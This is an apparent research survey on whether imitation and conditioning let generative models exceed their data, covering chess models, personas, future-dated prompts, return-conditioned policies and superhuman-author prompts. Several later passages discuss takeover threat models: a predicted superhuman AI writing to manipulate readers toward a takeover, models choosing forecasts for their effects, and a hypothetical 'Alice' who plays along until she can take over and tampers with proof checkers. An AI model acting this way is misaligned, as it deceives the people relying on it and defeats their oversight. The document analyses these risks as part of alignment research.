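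Karvonen also gave the network something close to a strange prompt by starting games with 20 random moves. Its win rate against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. One explanation Karvonen offers is that the network treated the random moves as evidence of weak players and predicted more weak play. Adding a "high skill" vector to its internal state raised the win rate in these games to 43.2%, so the network had been capable of better moves than it was making. On normal boards, the same change only raised the win rate from 69.6% to 72.3%. The vector did not recover the whole loss, and some of the drop may reflect positions that were unfamiliar or bad for the network.

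Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, found similar unused knowledge in Maia-2, a chess model that is given the players' ratings and doesn't have to infer them. They chose positions where the model blunders when told that the players are weak and finds the best move when told that they are strong. In the lowest rating band, it chose the best move 14.4% of the time. Yet simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts from its internal state with about 96% accuracy, almost regardless of the rating. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves to 82.8%. The author a model settles on can therefore determine how much of its knowledge it uses in its output.

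### Personas in language models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether larger language models adopt a persona in the way Bayes' rule would predict. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model up to 128 example exchanges, in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as, for instance, a psychopath or a moral nihilist would. In their formula, the log odds of the persona $c$ after $N$ examples are

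$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant $b$ gives the log odds before any examples, $\gamma$ the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ how quickly the effect of further examples diminishes. The persona becomes more likely than not once $N$ exceeds $(-b/\gamma)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, a persona with a $b$ twice as negative would need four times as many examples.

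The model's probability of answering in character followed this pattern, rising slowly, then quickly, and then levelling off. Bigelow and colleagues also shifted the curve by adding a persona vector to the model's internal state, which acted like a change in $b$. With a term for this shift, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with held-out results.

The fit is very close, though an S-shaped curve with a few adjustable constants can fit many gradual changes. The researchers studied only small post-trained models, allowed two explanations at a time and fitted averages over many answers. The mixture for a strange prompt would have many more explanations, some with tiny prior weights.

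*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) examines a post-trained model's internal state as the model reads a list of first-person statements by one persona. The internal state moved towards the state typical of that persona, with an average final coefficient of 0.96. The paper notes that stronger conclusions are difficult because nobody knows a language model's prior over personas, so there is no correct answer from Bayes' rule to compare with the coefficients.

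A model could also pick one author instead of averaging over several. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) suggests that a model may search through possible explanations and switch suddenly from one to another. If so, the shares in the table would be a poor guide to any single reply, and a small change to the prompt could switch the model to a different author.

### Author or style

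Perhaps models just continue the style of the prompt, so that a page that looks like a research report gets more of the same, whoever might have written it. This explains the "ARC Technical Report" sample about as well as the mixture does. Hubinger and colleagues also found that a GPT-3.5 model accepted an article about snowy weather in New York as authentic even when it was dated July, which someone trying to work out the article's source should have noticed.

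Andreas quotes a sample in which the narrator says they had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then recalls that she always made it for them when they were a child. Every sentence suits a sad memoir, but no coherent author would write them all. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. An ideal reasoner who treated the examples as independent evidence would give the same answer whatever their order.

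*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write summaries of news articles as various characters, then asked the model which summaries were its own. It also measured how much more uncertain the model was about each next word when reading a summary as its usual Assistant than as the character who wrote it. The larger this gap, the less often the model claimed the summary (*r* = −0.88). But Bayes' rule would also use predictability to compare authors, so this result fits either account. The model also readily disowned text it had memorised, so it did not claim everything it found predictable.

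The chess results are harder to explain by style because a game record contains almost no prose. The untrained network gives some idea of how well a classifier can do using surface patterns alone, and training improved on that by 21 percentage points.

Style can also carry information about the author. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that generated the claim that the United States has 38 states after developers trained it to use archaic bird names. They interpret this as the model placing its Assistant character in the 19th century. The style account could also cover this result by treating the 38 states as part of the style of old texts, but a notion of style that includes the writer's century and beliefs is already close to a model of the writer.

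The accounts make different predictions when the quality of the writing doesn't match the quality of the reasoning. After several errors in an elegantly written proof, a model that infers authors should predict more errors, while one that follows style should mainly predict more elegant prose. Researchers could test this by taking proofs with and without errors, writing each in both polished and clumsy prose, and measuring how often the model's next step is correct. If the model mainly follows style, a request for a superhuman proof would mostly produce text that resembles published mathematics. That would disappoint the user, but it would be safer than a prediction of what a superhuman AI would write.

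## Documents dated in the future

A user who wants research that nobody has done yet can prompt a model for a document dated in the future. Hubinger and colleagues consider asking for what will be on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, in 2050. To answer well, the model would have to work out a plausible history of the coming decades and then write what researchers had learned by then.

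### Forecasts and fakes

Given a document dated 2050, the model might forecast a text that someone will write that year, or it might imitate a present-day author pretending to write in 2050. Either text could look like a research paper, but a present-day author doesn't know what researchers will have discovered by 2050, so a good imitation of that author won't contain those discoveries.

If the model weighs explanations as the mixture account describes, it will usually treat a document dated in the future as a fake. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in a billion to a document in its data coming from 2050, and one in a million to the document being a present-day text with a 2050 date. It then assigns a probability of about 0.1% to a prompt with that date being genuine. If the model has instead learned that data collection ended for good in 2025, that probability is zero, and no further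 detail in the prompt can raise it. Hubinger and colleagues think a model has some reason to assign a nonzero probability, because its training text already covers many years and developers sometimes pretrain a model on text up to 2021 and then train it further on text from 2022.

Researchers' tests from early 2023 suggested that when models of the time were asked for documents dated in the future, they mostly wrote fakes. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the real present even when told to write from a future date. The researchers also asked one version of it whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, but it did so erratically, and could reject an article dated 2050 yet accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report on the Democrats' success in the midterm elections when the report was dated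 to years without midterms. The researchers tentatively concluded that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction.

The researchers had also once thought that a future date could improve a model's answers. Their original example added a future date to the prompt, but further tests convinced them that the effect wasn't clearly real, so they replaced that example with the "ARC Technical Report" one.

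Forecasting researchers still use such prompts, usually for events near enough that the forecasts can be checked. *Time-R1* (2025) asks a model for news items from a given future date and specifies that they should not read like predictions from the present. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) includes a prompt for a film script set the day after an event, in which two well-known forecasters discuss whether it happened. Because the script is openly fiction, the user can't be sure that it contains the model's best forecast.

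### What a date in the prompt changes

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used verb tense to measure more precisely which year a model treats as the present. They gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". The model's implied present is the first year for which the past tense is less likely. Across 13 base models, it differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years.

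They then told a post-trained version of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, what the current year was, trying each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. When asked for the year, the model answered correctly 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. The present implied by its tenses always fell between 2019 and 2030. For example, when told the year was 2058, the model named 2058 but used the past tense only for years before 2030.

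Larger models did better on tense, but not reliably. The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 used the right tenses for 53.3% of the years and the 9-billion version for 1.1%, although both always named the right year.

Further training on data with every year shifted by a constant moved the model's implied present to 2040 when the target was 2041, but left it at 2022 when the target was 2223. Editing the model's weights directly brought the present implied by its tenses to within six years of every target tested, but the model still gave the current year as 2022 or 2023. So the model may have no single "now" that a date could reset.

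Tense is only a small part of writing from another year, and an exact match is a strict standard. The researchers also put the year in a general instruction, which might affect a model differently than a date at the top of a newspaper article. But the results suggest that a model can accept a date and still write from the present, as GPT-3.5 seemed to do.

Other researchers have tried to make models forecast as if from an earlier date, so that they can test the forecasts against known outcomes. In one prompt from *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), researchers told the model that its memory ended on a certain 31 December and that it must assume it had never learned anything later, however obvious. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), nine models had to answer 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus using only knowledge from before 2023. The models'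 training data covered the outcomes of 201 questions but not the other 276.

Li and colleagues scored each forecast by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better and a constant guess of 50% scores 0.25. If the instruction had worked, the models would have scored equally well on both sets of questions, but it closed only 48% of the gap on average and 33% for politics and geopolitics.

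The remaining gap could mean that the later questions were harder. To check, the researchers compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned anything from after the imposed date, so a reader would have had trouble noticing that knowledge of later events was still improving their forecasts.

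These prompts asked for accurate forecasts, which encourages a model to use all the information it has learned. Prompts for period writing don't have that problem, but they haven't worked well either. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that leading models write convincingly as people from the past when prompted to. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text assigned the best probabilities to period answers, but commercial models were much better at writing their own answers. No model was fully persuasive, even though plenty of text from those years is available for training, while none exists yet from 2050.

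### Models that stop in the past

A model whose training text ends in 1930 faces a problem with 1950 similar to the one today's models face with 2050, but researchers can already check its predictions. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and surveys similar projects, including the Ranke-4B models and TypewriterLM. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM in full in *A Language Model from 1913*. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* presents a more recent series with a new cut-off every month, and Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present the largest model limited to old text that they know of.

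| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | 1913 to 1946, depending on version |
| Point-in-time models | Up to 4 billion | 1 trillion | Monthly, 2013 to 2024 |

Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the "On This Day" feature of the *New York Times* and measured how surprising each one was to talkie, in bits per byte of text. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This shows that the model has less information about later decades, but not whether it can predict events in them at all. To test this, researchers could compare its surprise at real events with its surprise at invented ones that would have seemed equally plausible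 in 1930. Lower surprise at the real events would show that the model has some foresight.

Some documents in the collection have the wrong date, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes, so talkie has picked up some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This complicates tests of its predictions, because a correct prediction about the 1940s might just repeat something in its training data.

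The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...* reports that the model, talkie, predicts that there will probably be no second world war and describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. A writer in 1930 might well have said the same, so the model could be imitating such a writer, or it could be making its own best forecast and doing badly. This distinction only matters for a model that can predict the future better than the people it imitates.

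Predicting new ideas would be even more useful than predicting events. Levine and colleagues propose testing whether models like talkie can come up with inventions and discoveries made after their cut-off, such as Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Carlson's 1942 patent for the process behind photocopying. They also ask, as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has, whether a model trained on data up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

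Levine and colleagues have so far reported a much easier test, in which models trained on text from before 1931 saw a few example Python programs and had to write new ones. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one, the model turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. They say this ability is still far from notable but is improving slowly with scale. The models are also held back by their training data. For the same amount of computing, training on raw machine transcriptions of old pages gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Failure to reinvent the helicopter would therefore be weak evidence of what a larger model with cleaner data could do.

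### Training a model to look ahead

Hubinger and colleagues think it quite likely that developers can train models to predict the future, even if models don't do so by default. One method is to present the training data in the order people wrote it. At each step the model has seen only earlier text and has to predict what comes next, so making a short-term forecast after training resembles its training task.

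Training in time order doesn't seem to reduce general ability much. *Sequential Helium 6B* (Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues, 2026) reports the same average of 77.0 on a standard set of benchmarks for a model trained in time order and one trained on shuffled data. The time-ordered model also had more up-to-date knowledge. In *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), small models trained in time order needed 44 to 52% fewer steps to learn new versions of facts that change over time. These are advantages in keeping knowledge current, and neither result shows that the models can predict further into the future.

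Hubinger and colleagues note that it is hard to train a model to make long forecasts, because data that arrive day by day train it to predict one day ahead, while gaps of 20 years leave very few training examples. They hope that a model that reliably predicts short periods could extend its forecasts step by step, but are less confident that it would generalise directly to long ones. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It finds that models do steadily worse as the gap between training and test data grows, and that performance drops more when they go from past to future than from future to past.

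Another method is to label training documents with their dates, so that a user can ask for a document dated later than any in the data. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, found that training on text together with its date improved predictions for years after the training data ended. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, trained models to predict later abstracts of language technology papers from how earlier abstracts had changed. These models beat strong models that had the most recent text but no information about time. Models can therefore forecast text to some extent, but predicting that more papers will mention a method is much easier than predicting what those papers will find.

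The labels also have to be accurate. A model trained on some wrong dates learns that dates can be wrong, and because it has never seen a true label of 2050, it may treat that label as a mistake. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend that developers commit to using only genuine labels in training. Users could still type false labels afterwards, as long as these never enter the training data. The errors in talkie's collection suggest that perfect labels would be hard to achieve.

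Training with labels can also make a model perform worse without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse than those trained without them at inferring a text's source from a short prompt, but did equally well with a longer one. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), developers put a label such as the web address before each document for the first 90% of training, then left it out so that the model would also work without labels.

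Hubinger and colleagues suggest placing the labels at random points within documents. A user could then start a label partway through a text and let the model fill in the date. If the model continued a paper from 2050 and then dated it to the present, that would be good evidence that the model had been writing a fake.

### How far to generalise

If such training works and the model really forecasts what people will read in 2050, the result could be worse than a fake, according to the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He considers prompting the model for one of his own posts from 2050. If the model generalises too little, it repeats things he already knows. If it generalises very well and AI is going to take over before 2050, it predicts the takeover and returns what a superhuman AI would write under his name. That text would presumably be written to influence readers in ways that help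 bring the takeover about. To be useful and safe, the model must generalise far enough to produce new research but not so far that it predicts the AI, and nobody knows whether this middle range exists or how wide it is.

The argument depends on the model predicting a takeover. One reader objected that people aren't nearly certain enough of a takeover to rely on this. Wentworth replied that the relevant certainty is the model's, and that a model able to predict research decades ahead would probably also predict with confidence whether a takeover would happen. If the model confidently predicted that things would go well, the prompt would be much safer.

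Wentworth measures the difficulty in bits, where each bit halves the set of possible futures. If the model gives humanity a 1-in-32 chance of a good outcome, selecting a good future takes 5 bits, since 2⁵ = 32. A chance of one in a million takes about 20 bits. He thinks imitating humans can safely provide only a few bits, so it helps most when humanity is already close to success.

The number of bits matters partly because rare outcomes tend to have strange causes. Suppose the chance that researchers solve the problem in the ordinary way is one in ten million, and the chance that a nuclear war stops AI development is one in a million. If a user selected futures without a takeover, ten would contain the war for each one in which researchers solved the problem. Wentworth concludes that the user would need to specify the desired future in much more detail.

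Wentworth also doubts that a prompt can select the future he wants, a counterfactual world in which researchers work for decades in a stable environment without an AI takeover. A prompt conditions on text, and all the text comes from the actual world. If someone writes "this report comes from a world where AI development stopped", the model predicts what follows those words in the actual world, where their author is probably a novelist or a person testing a model. Reaching a different world would require changing the model's internal workings, and he knows of no method reliable enough for something so complicated.

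A reader suggested leaving 2050 out of the prompt and asking for a post by a researcher who has spent 30 years in a stable, research-friendly environment. The reader argued that fiction already contains many counterfactual worlds, and that a good enough prompt might get the model to treat this one as fact. Wentworth answered that authors in the actual world wrote that fiction and don't know what someone in the safer world would discover. He thought a model might learn how posts change from year to year and extend the trend to 2050. But the training text contains no variation between worlds with and without an AI takeover, so the model has no similar trend to extend.

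The point about the safer world seems right, but some scholars have had 30 quiet years, and a model can learn from what they wrote. However, the user wants the solution to a problem that none of those scholars solved.

Another reader objected to counting bits as a measure of how far the model must generalise. A particular day-by-day sequence of ordinary weather over a month is extremely unlikely but not strange. If rain and sun were equally likely each day, specifying the weather for 20 days would take 20 bits. A more useful version might specify weather that lowers turnout in certain districts, which helps elect politicians who favour strict limits on AI. Each step is plausible, and together they make a dangerous AI less likely.

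The same reader objected that a model might infer that an AI had arranged the convenient weather. Ten tossed coins have a 1-in-1,024 chance of all showing heads, but the result is no surprise if someone arranged them. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a powerful AI already existing and producing whatever the user specifies. Any chain of events with less than about a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening by accident (about 10 bits) is then more likely to be the AI's work. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar limit for any condition on what people observe. In the weather example, the limit is much less strict if the AI has no reason to choose that particular pattern.

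### Predictions that people read

A forecast of 2050 also has to account for its own effects. If people today read a predicted paper from 2050 that contains a new proof, nobody will publish that proof as a discovery in 2050, and the forecast will be wrong. To get the paper, the user needs a prediction of a world in which nobody saw the prediction.

Other forecasts can cause the outcomes they predict. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model predicts that the stock market will fall, and the prediction leads investors to sell, which causes the fall. If $f(x)$ is the outcome after people read the forecast $x$, a self-consistent forecast is a fixed point of $f$, meaning that $x=f(x)$. There may be several fixed points.

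Suppose a share will end the year at between $90 and $110 if the forecast is $100. If the forecast is zero, frightened investors sell, the company fails and the price falls to zero. Both forecasts are self-consistent, but the forecast of zero has the smaller error because its outcome is certain. A model that looked for the most accurate forecast would predict the collapse and so cause it. Investors might sell even if they knew about this effect, because each one who expects the price to fall is still better off selling.

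A reader of Wentworth's argument was more hopeful and suggested that if the model doubles the chance of success, the only fixed point is success. But if a forecast of probability $p$ raises the true probability to $2p$, up to a maximum of 1, certain failure is also a fixed point, because doubling zero gives zero.

It is unclear whether an imitator would look for fixed points. During training, its predictions never influence the text it has to predict, so training neither rewards nor penalises it for considering its own influence. However, the training text includes people reasoning about how others will react to their forecasts, and a model could learn to do the same. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible that some models would go further and choose predictions for their effects. They regard this as dangerous because stable, predictable worlds are not generally good.

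Hubinger and colleagues discuss a way to ask about a world where nobody reads the forecast. People would commit to ignoring the model's output whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, and the prompt would state that it had. The paper from 2050 could then contain a proof that was new to its readers. But the model might predict that an AI had tampered with the generator, or that other predictive models would infer its output and act on it. Hubinger and colleagues are therefore pessimistic about this method. They see somewhat more hope in conditioning on a world with no powerful AI, which is close to the counterfactual world that Wentworth thinks a prompt cannot reach.

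## Asking for a higher score than any demonstrator reached

A program can score every attempt at a video game, whereas nobody can check a forecast of 2050 yet. Researchers can therefore ask an imitator trained on recorded play for a higher score than any in the recordings and measure what it achieves. Most demonstrators in these tests are software agents, so the results show how imitators extrapolate beyond their data, but not beyond human performance.

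### Labelling episodes with their scores

Return conditioning means training a policy on recorded behaviour labelled with its score, then asking it for a chosen score. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) does this with the kind of network used in language models. Each step of a recorded episode is labelled with its return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end. An episode with rewards of 2, 0 and 3 gets the labels 5, 3 and 3. The network learns to predict the next action from the recent labels, situations and actions.

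The user enters a desired score as the network's first label. After each action, a program subtracts the reward earned from the label, so a request for 5 becomes 3 after a reward of 2. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the request is a target for behaviour, not an estimate of what is achievable. *RvS* (2021) describes a simpler version, in which the label is the average future reward per step and the network's only other input is the current situation.

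With unlimited data, the policy follows from Bayes' rule, as Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show. Let $\beta(a\mid s)$ be how often demonstrators take action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $g$ be the requested score. Then

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

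Suppose half the demonstrators turn left at a junction and half turn right. Of those who turn left, 30% finish with 10 points, compared with 10% of those who turn right. When asked for 10 points, the policy turns left 75% of the time.

Requests within the recorded range can work very well. In one test by Chen and colleagues, an agent had to pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. Random actions succeeded 3.1% of the time. A Decision Transformer trained on 10,000 random episodes succeeded 94.6% of the time, but a network that copied only the successful episodes did about as well, at 95.1%. The label had mainly helped the Decision Transformer pick out the best demonstrations.

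*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact conditioning on success never makes a policy less successful and keeps it close to the recorded behaviour. The improvement can be very small. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and demonstrators choose them equally often, conditioning on success raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%, while always taking the better action would give 50.5%. The proof assumes that success is possible under the recorded behaviour, which is false when the requested score is higher than any demonstrator could reach.

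### What happens above the recorded range

When no recorded episode achieves the requested score, $P(g\mid s)$ is zero and the formula gives 0/0, just as it does for text that no human has written. The network still outputs an action, which depends on how the network generalises.

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on simulated robots by requesting an expert's score, whether or not any demonstration in the data had reached it. The table gives their results for HalfCheetah, a running robot, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. The last column shows RvS with their proposed correction.

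| Source of the recordings | RvS | Decision Transformer | Corrected RvS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent about a third as good as the expert | 16.2 | 42.5 | 42.2 |
| The training history of such an agent | −0.4 | 34.5 | 40.4 |
| Half from such an agent, half from an expert | 83.4 | 87.2 | 91.1 |

All three methods did well when the data included expert episodes. Without them, Decision Transformer levelled off and RvS collapsed. In tests by Chen and colleagues, plain imitation of the first kind of data, with no score labels, reached 43.1, which is much better than RvS did when asked for expert performance.

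Nguyen and colleagues suspected that Decision Transformer's performance levelled off because the model could ignore the requested score. It receives the requested score and the situation as separate tokens, and can give little weight to a score that is unfamiliar. When they merged the two into one token, performance fell quickly once the request exceeded the recorded range. The effect of high requests also depended on the data. On a walking robot, RvS's performance held up when many recorded episodes were good, but dropped when most had low scores.

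The correction trains the network on high-scoring episodes more often. It also raises the score labels of the top 5% of episodes above the best recorded score, and trains the network to take roughly the same actions as in those episodes. The network thus learns to respond to a request for a score above the recorded best with the best behaviour it has seen. This raised RvS's average score across nine datasets from 64.6 to 76.5.

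Evidence that requesting a high score can make a model beat its best demonstrator is weaker than it first appears. Chen and colleagues report that Decision Transformer sometimes extrapolates, for example in the submarine game Seaquest. They requested 1,450 points, about five times the best score they give for the data, which implies a best recorded score of about 290. The model scored 1,129, but plain imitation without a request scored 969. In another game, Qbert, the best recorded score works out to about 500, and plain imitation scored 2,464. Imitators can beat their demonstrators by averaging out errors, but gains this large from plain copying are hard to believe. The requests and the final scores were probably on different scales, in which case comparing them is weak evidence of extrapolation. Nguyen and colleagues used the same requests and also report beating the best recorded scores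 in these two games, so their claim is open to the same doubt.

Some models do benefit from requests for high returns. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DWM, a model that predicts the next several steps of an episode for a requested return. Across nine robot datasets, it usually performed best when the requested return was above the highest in the data. However, a model can do better with such a request than with a lower one and still fall short of the best recorded episode.

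Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, found that several more recent versions of Decision Transformer still miss the requested score by a large margin. On HalfCheetah, behaviour barely changed with the request. They add a Q-function, a second network that estimates the total future reward of each action, and penalise the policy during training whenever a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value.

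They prove that, if the data cover all possible actions, this policy approaches the action with the highest estimated value as the requested score grows without limit. A very high request therefore turns the imitator into an optimiser, which the argument for the safety of imitation doesn't cover. A value estimate can also lead a policy to actions that no demonstrator took. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) removed the best actions for a single situation from the data. Methods that used a value estimate could still choose actions missing from the data, but Decision Transformer had little ability to do so.

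### Luck and rare scores

Asking for a score that demonstrators did reach can also backfire if they reached it by luck. In an example adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, demonstrators choose a safe action half the time and a gamble the other half. The safe action always scores 0.99, while the gamble scores 1 with a probability of 1% and 0 otherwise. Only the gamble ever scores 1, so a policy conditioned on a score of 1 gambles every time and averages 0.01. It would have chosen the safe action if the requested score had been 0.99.

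Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give a general guarantee. Let $H$ be the number of steps in an episode, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest share of episodes, from any starting situation, that earn the requested score, and $\epsilon$ the largest chance that an action has an unusual result. If the request decreases as rewards arrive, the ideal policy's average score falls short of the request by at most

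$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

With ten steps and $\epsilon=0.0001$, the shortfall is at most 0.12 points if one episode in ten earned the requested score. If only one in a thousand did, the upper bound on the shortfall is about 10 points, the whole range of possible scores. If no episode did, $\alpha$ is zero and there is no guarantee.

When chance plays no part, $\epsilon$ is zero and any $\alpha$ above zero is enough, but only with unlimited data. In one constructed game without chance, the policy prefers the better first action only if the request exceeds $H/2$, and any smaller positive request makes it favour the worse action. The demonstrators score above $H/2$ with a probability of at most $10^{-H/2}$, or one in ten billion for a game of 20 steps.

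The scoring rule can make good episodes easier to recognise. In another experiment, the researchers recorded a point wandering around a plane and scored its path in different ways. When the score increased gradually towards a goal, return conditioning worked well. When they surrounded the goal with a ring that deducted points, most episodes that reached the goal lost more points than they gained, and the policies never learned to earn a positive score.

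### A path that no one has taken

An imitator might still beat every demonstrator by combining good parts of different episodes. This example, also adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, shows why return conditioning can fail to do this. Suppose the data consist of two-step walks. Walkers who start at home go to a bridge half the time and a park the other half. Those who reach the bridge always turn left into a field. Walkers who start at a mill always go to the same bridge and turn right to a market. Reaching the market earns 1 point, and every other walk earns nothing.

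The best route from home is to the bridge and then right. Walkers have taken each of its steps, but no one has walked the whole route. The table shows what the ideal policy does from home if it is given only its current place and the request.

| Request | First step | At the bridge | Chance of reaching the market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point throughout | Undefined, 0/0 | Turns right | Undefined |
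| 0 points throughout | Bridge half the time | Turns left | 0% |
| 0 points, then 1 at the bridge | Bridge half the time | Turns right | 50% |

The third request works best, but whoever makes it has to know to change it at the bridge. The result of the first request depends on how the network fills in the undefined step. If the network does what walkers from home usually do, it reaches the market half the time.

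A policy that sees the whole walk also faces conflicting evidence at the bridge. Every walker who came from home turned left, and every walker who scored a point turned right, so no walker in the data came from home and scored. Methods that work backwards from rewards avoid this conflict. Turning right at the bridge is worth 1 point, so reaching the bridge is also worth 1 point, and the best first step from home is towards the bridge.

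Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran a similar test with a moving point and a wall. Some recordings began at the test's starting position and moved upwards, while others began further left and moved to the goal. RvS did almost as well as methods that work backwards. Decision Transformer, which sees the earlier steps, failed completely because it kept moving upwards, like the recordings from that starting position. When the researchers added recordings that moved rightwards from the same position, RvS failed too. They concluded that RvS had succeeded earlier because it followed the usual first steps, not because of the request.

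Decision Transformer can combine episodes under some conditions. Chen and colleagues trained it on 1,000 random walks through a network of 20 points, then used it to find short routes to a goal. Its routes were nearly as short as possible, and 15.8% of them were new combinations of pieces from different walks. A random walker's next step doesn't depend on where it came from, so there was no conflict like the one at the bridge. The model also generated the requested scores itself, favouring short routes among those it predicted were possible, which kept the scores from falling far outside its data.

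### From score labels to prompts

A language model reads its whole context, as Decision Transformer does, so a conflict like the one at the bridge probably arises in writing too. Suppose everyone who started a proof a certain way got stuck, but someone working on another problem published the missing step. A good predictor of human text might continue the proof and get stuck too. A prompt asking for a successful proof would favor a continuation that succeeds, but no document in the training text would show how to combine the opening with the missing step.

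Levelling off may also carry over to human imitators. A model that names 2058 as the current year but still uses the verb tenses of the 2020s resembles a Decision Transformer that gives an unfamiliar label little weight.

Luck plays a more limited role in text. As Russo notes, writing a token just adds it to the text, so the writing process involves no luck of the kind in the gambling example. But the success of what someone wrote can still depend on luck. A prompt for advice from the investor with the year's highest return may select someone whose reckless bet paid off.

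Return conditioning differs from prompting a language model mainly in the quality of the label. In return conditioning, a program calculates the label from each episode, so every episode has a correct one. The labels are also numbers, which gives the network an order to extrapolate from. Phrases such as "by the greatest mathematician in history" appear in few documents, and a language model may treat them as signs of parody. If models have trouble exceeding their data even with accurate labels, such a phrase seems less likely to make them do so.

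However, the networks in these tests were small, and each learned one narrow task. A language model learns from widely varied text, and may have learned enough mathematics to fill a gap that a network trained only on running robots could not. Chess could help separate the effect of the label from the effect of broader knowledge. Researchers could give the chess model Maia-2 a player rating above any in its training data and measure the strength of its moves with a chess engine. They could then make the same request in words to a language model trained on both the same games and ordinary text. Chess suits this test because a collapse would be obvious from the moves, while a reader might miss one in a supposedly superhuman proof.

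## Prompts that name an expert or a superhuman author

A user who can't attach a calculated score to a proof or an essay can instead describe its author. A prompt for an answer by a professor of chemistry has plenty of human precedent, because many chemists have answered questions in writing. There is less precedent for the best chemist alive, since only a few people have ever held that position, and none for a chemist far better than any human.

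### Alice and her 47 open problems

Some alignment researchers have proposed prompting for a superhuman author. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn (2022) imagines a language model that predicts well whatever it is conditioned on. The model completes an interview with Alice, who introduces herself as the world's best alignment researcher, and she does well on a benchmark of research tasks. Alice could still be a brilliant and helpful researcher, an AI that plays along until it can take over, or an overconfident human who happened to score well.

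Jermyn adds 132 theorems to the prompt, each with a proof by Alice, to make the model less likely to imitate an overconfident human. Correct proofs are good evidence of mathematical ability, and also of ability in alignment research if the two abilities are correlated. But a user can only supply proofs that people have already found, and these can't show that Alice is much better than the best humans.

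Jermyn therefore suggests describing results without including them. In the new prompt, Alice has solved 47 open problems in mathematics and AI alignment, and three machine proof checkers and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions. The user doesn't need to know any of the solutions. Like any claim in a prompt, though, this one could come from a novelist. Jermyn points out that Alice might have taken over the world and manipulated the checkers, so he would begin the interview by asking her for some of the proofs and checking them on a trusted system. That should expose a fictional Alice too, since her author would have no proofs to give.

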